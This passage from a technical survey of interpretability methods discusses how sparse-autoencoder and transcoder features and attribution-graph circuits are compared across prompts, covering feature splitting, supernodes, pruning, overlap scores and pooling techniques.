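If this average is at least 0.8, the feature pushes the logits in roughly the same direction every time, and the researchers call the cloud a directed ray. A low average can have several causes. For example, if two changes point one way and a third points the opposite way, the pairwise cosines are 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33, even though all three changes lie on one line.

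The later tests therefore look for other kinds of order:

- a single line with changes in both directions
- two to four separate clusters of directions
- a subspace of two to eight dimensions that contains most of the cloud
- a common average direction with variation around it in only a few dimensions

A cloud that fails these tests counts as diffuse if it clearly spreads over many dimensions, and as undefined if no description fits. A small leftover class contains clouds that lie mostly along one line but don't qualify as a ray or a two-way line.

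### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues borrow the programming terms "value" and "pointer" to explain why the shape might depend on what a feature does. A value-like feature represents particular information. A feature for Paris, for example, may matter both in prompts about capitals and in prompts about holidays. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt contains. The right output may be "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so a feature that supports copying has to help promote different tokens even though the operation is the same.

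The experiment used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. One was a ReLU SAE and one a TopK SAE. The third was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The researchers selected features with five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal sequence copying | Output the token that followed the same random sequence earlier | 5 | 5 | 4 |
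| Word Content | Output the label that the prompt pairs with certain trigger words | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about made-up words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing a few examples | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

For each of the first four tasks, they used 50,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, divided into 1,000 groups. The prompts in each group share a template, a set of examples or a rule. They selected features that were active at the last position on at least 90% of all prompts and, in at least 90% of the groups, on at least 90% of the group's prompts. They report these 239 features together as pointer-like, although translation also depends on vocabulary the model learned in training. Some features are counted more than once because they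 were selected for several tasks.

For RAVEL, the researchers searched for the smallest set of features that can carry a fact from one prompt to another. Transplanting the features' activations from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model answer that Paris is in Japan, without changing its answers about other facts, such as the city's language. But the search selected about a fifth of the features in the ReLU dictionary, so many of them probably have little to do with countries. None of the selected features was among the pointer-like features.

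Groups of pointer-like features contribute to the tasks. Removing the nine Word Content features of the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random features that were about as active reduced it to 93.6%. The effect was weakest for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random features.

The next table gives the share of features in each shape class. For pointer-like features, it combines the three SAEs. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts, which were 40% to 59% of those selected.

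| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Subspace of two to eight dimensions | 1.3% | 10.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| Average direction with low-dimensional variation | 0% | 3.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| One direction (directed ray) | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
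| One line, both directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Several clusters | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Mostly one line, but unclear | 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Hardly any feature of either kind changes the logits in one consistent direction. This is a problem for steering, which strengthens or weakens a feature to control a model's output and often relies on such consistency. Value-like features more often have effects within a few dimensions, especially in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse, but this applies to 74 of the 80 pointer-like features that fitted some description, and the other 159 fitted none.

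The comparison between the two kinds is also uneven. Hoang and colleagues selected pointer-like features for being active across prompts with many different answers, so those features were already likely to have varied effects on the logits. They selected value-like features by their effect on a single kind of answer. Some of the difference in shape may therefore come from the selection.

### Whether a varying effect means a varying role

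Suppose removing a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 on one prompt and the logit of "car" by 2 on another, and changes nothing else. On both prompts the feature supports the token that the model should copy, and by the same amount. But the two logit changes have a cosine similarity of 0, so by this measure the feature does something completely different each time. With 64 prompts and 64 different answers, the changes would spread over 64 dimensions. The tests allow for at most eight, so a perfect copying feature would look disordered.

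Hoang and colleagues make the same point less formally and describe the diffuse effects as consistent with a stable role, but the effects are also consistent with other explanations. A feature could be active on all copying prompts because it responds to their format, and affect the output differently each time. Or it might have very little effect. The researchers scale every change to the same length, so a prompt on which the feature barely matters counts as much as one on which it determines the answer. The tiny changes on prompts where it barely matters could point in erratic directions and make the effects look diffuse.

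Separating these explanations requires measuring effects by role instead of by token. For each prompt, one would record how much removing the feature lowers the logit of the token to be copied, relative to the logits of other tokens in the prompt. Removing a copying feature should lower it on nearly every prompt, while removing a feature that only responds to the format would not be expected to. Removing groups of features is a rough version of this test, since it reduced accuracy on prompts with many different answers. But almost any damage to the model reduces accuracy, and the result doesn't show what each feature does.

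Knowing where the effects start to differ would also help. Hoang and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis at successive layers, because a feature with diffuse effects on the logits may still have simple effects nearby. If a feature helps the model copy a token, removing it should have similar effects on every prompt up to the layer where attention heads fetch that token, and different effects only after that. If the effects already differ within a layer or two of the feature, it probably takes part in different computations. Attention heads raise the same problem, because a head can keep its role while carrying different information.

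The argument also applies to value-like features, since the feature for French cities in the invented Lyon example would promote "French" or "France" depending on the question. Different logit effects alone therefore don't show that a feature shared by two circuits has a different role in each.

### A dictionary whose features interact

An ordinary SAE assumes that features simply add up. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, drop this assumption. Their encoder works in the usual way, but the decoder has extra terms for pairs and triples of features:

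$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i\,a_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}z_iz_j\,b_{ij}+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}z_iz_jz_k\,\gamma_{ijk}$$

Here $z_i$ is a feature's activation and $a_i$ is its usual decoder vector. The decoder adds the vectors $b_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ijk}$ when all the features in a pair or triple are active, and training sets their weights, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both weights are zero, this is an ordinary SAE. Storing a separate vector for every combination would take far too many parameters, so the decoder builds these vectors from a small set of shared directions. In GPT-2 small, the added terms make the SAE only about 3% larger.

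In the main example, "Starbucks", a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature are both active. Suppose "star" writes (1, 0, 0), "coffee" writes (0, 1, 0), and the pair adds (0, 0, 1) times the product of their activations. If "star" has an activation of 2 and "coffee" is inactive, removing "star" takes away (2, 0, 0). If "coffee" instead has an activation of 3, removing "star" takes away (2, 0, 6). The effect of "star" therefore depends on context even before any later layer acts. An ordinary SAE would need a separate Starbucks feature to write in the third direction.

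Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models of up to 2 billion parameters. The strength of the interaction between two features had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often they were active together, so the extra terms don't just record which features co-occur. A language model rated 70,000 of the pairs with stronger interactions and gave 12% of them a score above 0.9 for how well the interaction matched a combination of the two features' meanings. Single PolySAE features also predicted properties of a text, such as its topic or language, about 8 percentage points better on average.

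These results don't show that the language models themselves combine features by multiplication. PolySAE reconstructed the activations only about as well as ordinary SAEs, so an additive description fits the data equally well. In a steering experiment, the researchers added the decoder vectors of two features to GPT-2's residual stream. When they added the vectors for Canada and oil, for example, the model named the Keystone pipeline. PolySAE vectors worked better than ordinary SAE vectors for 21 of 27 combined concepts. But the researchers added only the features' usual vectors, $a_i+a_j$, without the interaction term, so the experiment tests the extra terms only indirectly.

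In a dictionary like this, comparing circuits would mean matching combinations of features as well as single ones. The "star" feature could be equally active on a prompt about Starbucks and one about film stars but contribute differently to each. Koromilas and colleagues didn't build circuits from PolySAE features, so it is unclear how often this would change the result of a comparison.

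## When different features play the same role

Two prompts can activate different features that play the same role. This happens mostly because dictionaries divide general concepts among narrower features, and because similar features recur in several layers.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a small dictionary might have one feature for US cities, while a larger one has separate features for New York, Los Angeles and Chicago and none for US cities in general. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't activate in some of the cases it should cover, because narrower features activate instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

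The pressure towards sparsity produces both effects. Suppose a model's stream has two entries, the first for being a US city and the second for whatever is special about New York. Boise is then (1, 0) and New York is (1, 1). One dictionary could have a "US city" feature that writes (1, 0) and a "New York" feature that writes (0, 1), with both active at "New York". In another dictionary, the "US city" feature still writes (1, 0), but the "New York" feature writes (1, 1) and reconstructs New York by itself. Both dictionaries reconstruct both cities perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because it activates one feature fewer at "New York". This requires the "US city" feature to stay inactive there. An encoder vector of (1, −1) achieves this by giving Boise a score of 1 and New York a score of 0.

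Splitting has a related cause. If only the general feature were active at "New York", the reconstruction would miss the second entry. A larger dictionary can fix this by giving individual cities their own features, without activating more features at once. This improves reconstruction most for cities that are common in the training data, which is presumably why the gaps are at New York and Los Angeles rather than Boise.

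Suppose two prompts each ask which country a city is in. At the city's name, one graph has the "New York" feature and the other has the "US city" feature, so matching features by index finds no overlap. But a later "United States" feature with the encoder vector (1, 0) receives the same input, 1, from either of them. Comparing the features' effects on later nodes reveals this common step. The example also shows why a general feature's absence from a graph is weak evidence that the model isn't using the general concept.

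### The "during" test

Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting directly. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for features active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

The result could mean that the model has several separate ways of arriving at "during", and the researchers allow that each feature may represent a different kind of context that calls for the word. However, the features became narrower as the dictionary grew, while the model stayed the same, which suggests that the dictionary is at least partly responsible. The twelve circuits also share at least their ending, because every feature that directly raises the logit of "during" has to write a vector that points partly along the same output vector.

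The researchers conclude that feature splitting makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features from the same category may be active on different prompts. Matching features by index therefore understates what two circuits share. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

### Similar features in successive layers

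Duplication across layers is a separate problem that arises partly from normalisation. The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and each layer normalises the stream by its size before reading it. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 into a stream of length 10, the vector is a tenth as long as the stream. This ratio falls to a fortieth once the stream's length reaches 40, unless later layers write the same information again. Per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each layer, use another feature for each repetition.

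For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in layer 1, because one feature can write to every later layer. This makes graphs shorter and easier to compare, since two prompts no longer look different merely because they repeat the same information in different layers. It also makes graphs less fragile, because one missing feature in a chain of seven can stop a researcher from tracing the path back to the input.

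But the shorter graph may leave out steps the model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of these steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder produces the right output through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

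*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the danger in a toy model that computes logical functions with a known circuit. Cross-layer transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results. The sparsity penalty helps explain why. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, three features are active. If A can write what B and C would have written, B and C can stay inactive and the penalty falls. Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. A toy example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, based on computing absolute values, shows that a transcoder can match a layer's output while using a different mechanism.

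Training one dictionary on several layers doesn't guarantee that it will merge duplicate features. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, which are dictionaries that learn a single set of features from the activations of many layers. On average, only one or two layers determine whether a crosscoder feature is active, even though its decoder weights are spread evenly over the layers and make it look as if it belongs to all of them. A check for duplicates in a joint dictionary should therefore cover what activates its features as well as which layers they write to.

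### Supernodes

Researchers can group features that play the same role on a prompt into a supernode. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example are one such group. Only the initial "D" mattered on that prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by different criteria, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to input tokens or output logits, or have similar edges. They generally want the nodes in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or by the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

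The size of a supernode affects how important it looks. In the acronym graph, the supernode for saying "D" as the first letter contained six features, while the one for saying "A" as the second letter contained one. Reversing the sign of that one feature barely changed the logit of "DAG", but an intervention five times as strong did change it. The first effect was small partly because the feature acts through another supernode, for saying "DA". Still, if a dictionary represents a role with six features on one prompt and one on another, the same intervention on a single feature could give very different results.

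Grouping features by hand is slow and, as the researchers say, probably loses information. They did not measure whether their groups were coherent, but left readers to judge. A more basic problem is that the groups depend on the prompt. If the invented organisation had been the "National Dental Analytics Group", features for "Dental" would presumably have played the same role as the "Digital" ones. In a sentence about digital cameras, the "Digital" features would matter because of the word's meaning, and its initial would be irrelevant. A researcher who reuses the supernode on a new prompt therefore has to check again that its features belong together.

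### Automatic grouping

*ADAG* (2026) groups features automatically by comparing both what activates them and how they affect the output. It sets negative similarities to zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.5 get a combined score of 0.64. If the output similarity is −0.6, the score is 0, however similar the inputs are. This keeps features with opposite effects apart, which matters because the effects of steering both at once would partly cancel out.

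*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5 mini to group features. The model first sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally revises the result. It is instructed to keep features for a concept separate from features that promote saying the word and from features that suppress it. Features with only a weak connection to the prompt or output go into an "Ungrouped" category, so the model doesn't have to find a role for every feature.

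Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, bases the groups on how features behave on other prompts. The method starts from the attribution graph of one prompt and keeps its most influential features. A language model lists the concepts involved, such as Texas or the relation between a state and its capital, and writes probes, new prompts with the same sentence structure but different content. "The capital of Texas" might become "the capital of California", for example. Birardi then records how each feature responds to every probe, including the token where it peaks and how concentrated its activity is:

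$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\text{peak}-\text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

If a feature's activation is 10 on one token and 0 on nine others, its mean is 1 and its sparsity is 0.9. If its activation is the same on every token, its sparsity is 0.

Fixed rules sort the features into three groups:

- Semantic features respond to a particular word or to a set of related words. The single-word type has to peak on the same word in at least 80% of probes.
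- Relationship features are active across a whole phrase, such as one linking a state and its capital, with a median sparsity below 0.45.
- "Say X" features promote a particular output. They are in layer 7 or later and peak on function words such as "is" or "the" in at least half of the probes.

The method groups only features that meet the conditions on at least 60% of the probes, and names them after the words they respond to or promote. One feature in layer 20 peaked on "is" and "the" in many contexts, most strongly just before "capital", so the method named it "Say capital". Birardi estimates that the method cuts the first analysis of a circuit from about two hours to between 10 and 20 minutes.

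The tests used five short prompts and a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B. Two scores measured how much of the graph the selected features covered, counting unselected features as unexplained. Replacement is the share of the influence from input tokens to the output that passes through features, and completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens. On average, replacement fell from 0.70 in the full graphs to 0.54, and completeness from 0.90 to 0.83. These scores barely depend on how the method groups the selected features, so they aren't evidence that the groups are right.

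Birardi tested the groups by comparing them with two geometric clusterings of the same features on the Michael Jordan prompt. One clustered features by the cosine similarity of their activations, and the other by layer and influence.

| Measure | Probe prompting | Cosine clustering | Layer clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the peak token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similarity of activation patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
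| Geometric compactness (silhouette score) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

Probe prompting does best on the first two measures, which concern behaviour, partly because its rules already group features by peak tokens and activation patterns. A fairer test would suppress all the features in a group and see whether they have the same effect. Birardi plans such interventions but reports none. The comparison also covers only one circuit. In another trial, English probes produced no valid groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit".

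In one experiment, 25 of 39 features from a prompt about Dallas and its state capital, Austin, showed matching behaviour on a related prompt about Oakland and Sacramento. Those 25 came from layer 6.3 on average, and the other 14 from layer 16.4. Most of the 14 promoted particular words, such as "Austin". On the second prompt, "Say Sacramento" features play the same role. The method's names for these features specify the word, so they don't show the shared role, and the category "Say X" is so broad that it also includes features that promote "Texas". A researcher would still have to define the role at a level in between, such as "say the capital of the state in question".

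### Dictionaries with several levels

Another approach is to train a dictionary that keeps general and specific features side by side. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, does this with a series of dictionaries, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Every level has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features, and training lowers a weighted sum of the errors:

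$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mat}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}\big(x,\hat{x}^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(j)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of level $j$. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "US city" feature from the two-entry model but no "New York" feature. At "New York", the squared error is 2 if "US city" is inactive and 1 if it writes (1, 0), so training favors keeping it active there. A "New York" feature in a larger level only has to add (0, 1).

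*HiPACE* (2026) works out when adding the specific feature reduces the total loss. Activating it adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ and lowers the squared error by $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the specific part, so the loss falls only if $\lambda<\alpha^2$. The corresponding threshold for an ordinary SAE is higher, so a Matryoshka SAE may lose faint distinctions at a lower penalty. *HiPACE* assumes that the smallest level learns the general concept, which the training objective alone doesn't guarantee.

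In most measurements, nesting reduces feature splitting and absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results on Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less splitting and absorption than other types, and their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. *Tree SAE* (2026) also reports that Matryoshka SAEs and its own hierarchical design did better than TopK SAEs on both problems, at different levels of sparsity. Hierarchy hasn't eliminated these problems, though, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation* proposes further training to reduce redundancy and stabilise what the features mean.

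The sources disagree about how accurately Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations. The SAEBench summary calls their reconstruction competitive, but *C²R* (2026) excludes them from the methods that reconstruct accurately. Among those methods, *C²R* claims the lowest rates of splitting and absorption for its own approach, which adds a consistency requirement across training examples instead of nesting dictionaries. For circuits, poorer reconstruction would leave more of the computation outside the features. Repeating the "during" test with a nested dictionary would show more directly whether more general features are worth that loss. A single feature active on all twelve prompts would be strong evidence that they are.

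After the main dictionary is trained, researchers can use a meta-SAE, like the second SAE that broke the Einstein feature into parts, to look for parts that features share. If a feature for Marie Curie also contained the part for scientists, a researcher could match it with the Einstein feature as "scientist" but keep the two separate for questions about nationality.

Levinson instead proposes a training penalty that discourages features built from shared parts. In GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average association between pairs of features, measured by which tokens activated them, by 7.5%. The strongest penalty increased this association by up to 3.8%, and Levinson suggests that it forced features apart even where they had something real in common. The measure doesn't count cases of splitting or absorption. More specific features can also make shared circuits harder to find. An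 ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "let", but the SAE trained with the penalty had separate features for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and giving permission. Two prompts that use "let" in different senses would share a feature in the ordinary SAE, but might not in the penalized one.

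## How circuits from different prompts are matched and scored

Most comparisons of whole circuits produce a single overlap score. A researcher computes a circuit for each prompt, prunes it, decides what counts as a match, scores the overlap and compares the score with a baseline. The choices made at each step can change the conclusion.

### One pair of circuits, four scores

Suppose circuit A contains feature F12 at position 4, and F12, F30 and F41 at position 9. Circuit B contains F12 at position 6, and F30 and F52 at position 11. The usual score is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of elements the circuits share by the number in either:

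$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

| What counts as a match | Shared | In either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature, same position number | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Same feature, same role of the position | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Same feature | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Same feature, with F41 and F52 grouped | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The second row assumes that positions 4 and 6 both hold the subject of the sentence and positions 9 and 11 are both the last token. A schema like those of Haklay and colleagues can supply such correspondences. The second row's score is lower than the third row's because only circuit A has F12 active at the last token. The last row treats F41 and F52 as one supernode, which requires evidence that they play the same role on both prompts.

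None of these scores is wrong, but "the circuits overlap by 50%" means little without the rule used to calculate it. The last rule is the easiest to abuse, because someone who groups features after seeing which ones failed to match can push almost any score towards 1. It's safer to choose the groups beforehand, using other prompts.

Edges are harder to match than nodes, because both ends have to match as well as the connection. If circuit A has the edges F12→F30 and F30→F41, and circuit B has F12→F30 and F30→F52, they share one edge out of three. Grouping features changes the edges too. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ as a weighted average:

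$$E_{S\to T}=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}x_t\sum_{s\in S}P_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T}x_t}$$

Here $P_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, and $x_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group. Suppose group $T$ has two members. One gets half of its input from $S$ and none from its own group. The other gets 0.2 from $S$ and 0.6 from its own group. Weighting by $x_t$ gives an edge of (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 1.4 = 0.41, compared with 0.35 for a plain average. Members that get most of their input from their own group therefore dilute the group's outside input less.

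Jaccard similarity also gives a minor feature as much weight as a decisive one. A weighted version takes each feature's influence in the two circuits, adds up the smaller values, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If F12, F30 and F41 have influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in circuit A, and F12, F30 and F52 have influences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in circuit B, the weighted score is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, compared with 0.5 unweighted.

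### How pruning changes the sets

An unpruned attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers usually compare pruned ones. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total going into the same node. The resulting shares form a matrix $P$. Summing over paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

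$$N=P+P^2+P^3+\dots=(I-P)^{-1}-I$$

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits and keeps the top ones as long as their combined share of the total influence stays within a threshold, 0.8 by default. Suppose a logit receives an edge of 3 from F30 and one of −1 from F41, so their shares by absolute value are 0.75 and 0.25. F30 gets half of its input from F12 and half from F8, while F41 gets all of its input from F12. F12 then has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and F8 has 0.375. The four influences add up to 2. F30 and F12 account for 69% of that, and adding F8 would bring it to 88%, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps only F30 and F12. F41 is pruned even though it is active and acts directly on the logit.

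A second step prunes the edges. With the default settings, the two steps typically leave about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They also pruned the graph of one prompt, which asks for the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group", at four thresholds. The last column below is calculated from their node counts, which is possible because lowering the threshold only removes nodes.

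| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness | Jaccard similarity with the largest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The prompt's overlap with itself can therefore be as low as 0.11 when its graphs are pruned at different thresholds. Using the same threshold doesn't guarantee graphs of similar size, however. If influence is spread over 137 nodes on one prompt and 55 on another, the Jaccard similarity can't exceed 0.40, even if the larger graph contains every node in the smaller one. Keeping a fixed number of nodes makes the graphs the same size, but they may then account for different shares of the computation.

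A score is more convincing if it holds at several thresholds. It also helps to look up each unmatched feature in the other prompt's unpruned graph. A feature that was active there but fell below the pruning threshold is much weaker evidence of a different mechanism than one that was inactive.

Researchers sometimes prune further by hand. Ameisen and colleagues often leave "boring" but necessary features out of their diagrams, such as those indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. They suggest that one could do this more systematically by comparing a family of prompts and excluding the features present on all of them. That would make the differences between prompts easier to see, but it would be a bad way to prepare graphs for an overlap score because it removes the features the prompts share.

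### Error nodes and inactive features

Error nodes in an attribution graph represent the computation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. They have edges to later nodes but no incoming edges, and no feature index or label. Error nodes at the same layer on different prompts can't be matched the way features can, because they may represent entirely different information.

Most comparisons leave out error nodes, which is risky if those nodes account for much of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for a password-stealing program, disguised with scrambled letters and random capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The graph for a plainly worded request might share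 these refusal features, but comparing the two graphs wouldn't show whether the model recognises both requests in the same way.

The replacement score that Birardi used roughly indicates how much a comparison covers, because it counts only influence that passes through features. On a prompt that ends in "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, and the graph from per-layer transcoders had 0.37. Their completeness scores, which are more lenient, were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Even if two graphs with replacement scores of 0.61 overlapped perfectly, more than a third of the influence from input to output would remain uncompared.

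Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, the "can't answer" features appear in the graph for Michael Batkin, an invented person, but not in the graph for Michael Jordan. Comparing the two graphs therefore reveals a step that neither shows on its own.

An overlap score can miss this step even when both prompts use it. If one prompt is about Michael Jordan and another is about Serena Williams, the model presumably suppresses the "can't answer" features on both. Neither graph then includes those features, so the shared suppression doesn't count towards the overlap. They would appear in the graph for a third prompt about an unknown person. Researchers can also add an inactive feature to a graph by hand if they suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest narrowing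 the search to features that become active when a single other feature is ablated, though they haven't tested this.

### Pooling several prompts

The overlap between two prompts can depend on accidents of wording, so it is useful to combine several prompts of each kind. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer a procedure for this, although they designed it for a different comparison. They use an existing technique to change one fact in Gemma-2-2B, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then compute attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder. Each node $n$ gets a score for how much it changed:

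$$\phi_n=\frac{|a'_n-a_n|}{\max(a'_n,a_n)}\;|I'_n-I_n|$$

Here $a_n$ and $a'_n$ are the node's activations before and after the edit. $I_n$ is its influence on the old answer before the edit, and $I'_n$ is its influence on the new answer afterwards. The first factor is 1 if the node is active in only one of the graphs.

To pool the scores over several rephrasings of the same fact, the procedure has four steps:

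1. Within each prompt, add up a feature's scores at all token positions, since positions don't line up between rephrasings.
2. Divide the total by the median for that prompt, so that a prompt on which everything changes a lot doesn't dominate.
3. Discard any feature that becomes more active on some rephrasings and less active on others.
4. Combine the scores of each remaining feature with a power mean.

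Suppose a feature scores 0.2 and 0.4 at two positions in a prompt where the median is 0.3. Its score for the prompt is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. On another prompt, a total of 3 with a median of 1.5 would give the same result. If $\Phi_i(p)$ is the score of feature $i$ on prompt $p$, the power mean over $m$ prompts is

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ determines whether the result favours features that matter a little on every prompt or a lot on one. Suppose one feature scores 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four prompts and another scores 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With an exponent of 1/2, the first feature still gets 1, but the second gets (2/4)² = 0.25. With an exponent of 2, the first gets 1 and the second gets √(16/4) = 2. Friedman and Song call the version with exponent 1/2 "breadth" and the version with exponent 2 "peak". Breadth is better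 for finding what a set of prompts has in common.

None of these steps requires an edited model, so one could compare two kinds of prompt by pooling each feature's influence over the prompts of each kind and comparing the two lists. The third step would need care. It discards a feature after a single exception, so adding prompts can only shorten the list. It can also be too lenient, because it adds up the changes at all positions before checking their direction, so a feature that becomes much stronger at one position and almost as much weaker at another counts as having increased. Friedman and Song released the pooling tool without evaluating it, so it is unknown how well it separates stable features from accidental ones.

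### Comparing shapes instead of features

If two circuits come from different dictionaries or models, the features in one may have no counterparts in the other, but researchers can still compare the shapes of the graphs. Network motif analysis, a technique from systems biology, does this by counting how often small patterns of connections occur. A common pattern is the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third.

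Larger graphs contain more of every pattern, so the raw counts are usually compared with those from a set of randomised graphs in which every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. For attribution graphs, the randomised edges should also run only from earlier layers to later ones. If a graph has 120 feedforward loops, and the randomised graphs have 80 on average with a standard deviation of 10, its z-score for this pattern is (120 − 80) / 10 = 4. The z-scores for all patterns form the graph's profile. Scaling each profile to length 1 removes most of the effect of graph size, and the cosine similarity of two profiles then measures how alike the graphs' shapes are.

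The method doesn't need to match features because it ignores what they are, so a high similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In the invented example of Lyon and Quebec, both circuits are simple chains, but so is any circuit in which one feature activates another that promotes the answer. The way researchers build the graphs also makes them look alike. For instance, influence only runs forward, so no attribution graph contains a cycle.

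A graph's shape also depends on the dictionary. For the same model and the same prompt, which compares Zagreb and Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length from input to output of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shape may be useful for finding unusual graphs to examine more closely, but it can't show that the model uses the same features for the same purpose on two prompts.

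### Circuits for single prompts without a dictionary

Another way to avoid matching features is to build circuits from the model's own parts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) find the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks that matter on a single prompt. The candidate edges are the same for every prompt in a given model, so matching them is trivial, and there are no error nodes. However, an edge between two heads shows only that information passes between them, not what that information is.

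Wu and Barez score edges with the gradient-averaging version of edge attribution patching and keep the highest-scoring ones. To test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on prompt $q$, they use a measure called normalized deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}}(q)-L_{\text{circuit}}(q)}{L_{\text{model}}(q)-L_{\text{model}}(q')}\right|,\,1\right)$$

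$L$ is usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and $q'$ is the corrupt prompt. If the model scores 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, a circuit that scores 3 gets 0.75, and so does a circuit that scores 5. An older measure would give the second circuit 1.25, which is higher than the 1 it would give a circuit that matched the model exactly.

A circuit found from one prompt can be noisy. Wu and Barez scored edges on one prompt at a time for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and the resulting circuits of 1,000 edges recovered on average less than half of the model's performance. A task-level circuit of the same size recovered about 65% over the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the low recovery to noisy gradients and to scoring each edge separately, although edges can matter in combination.

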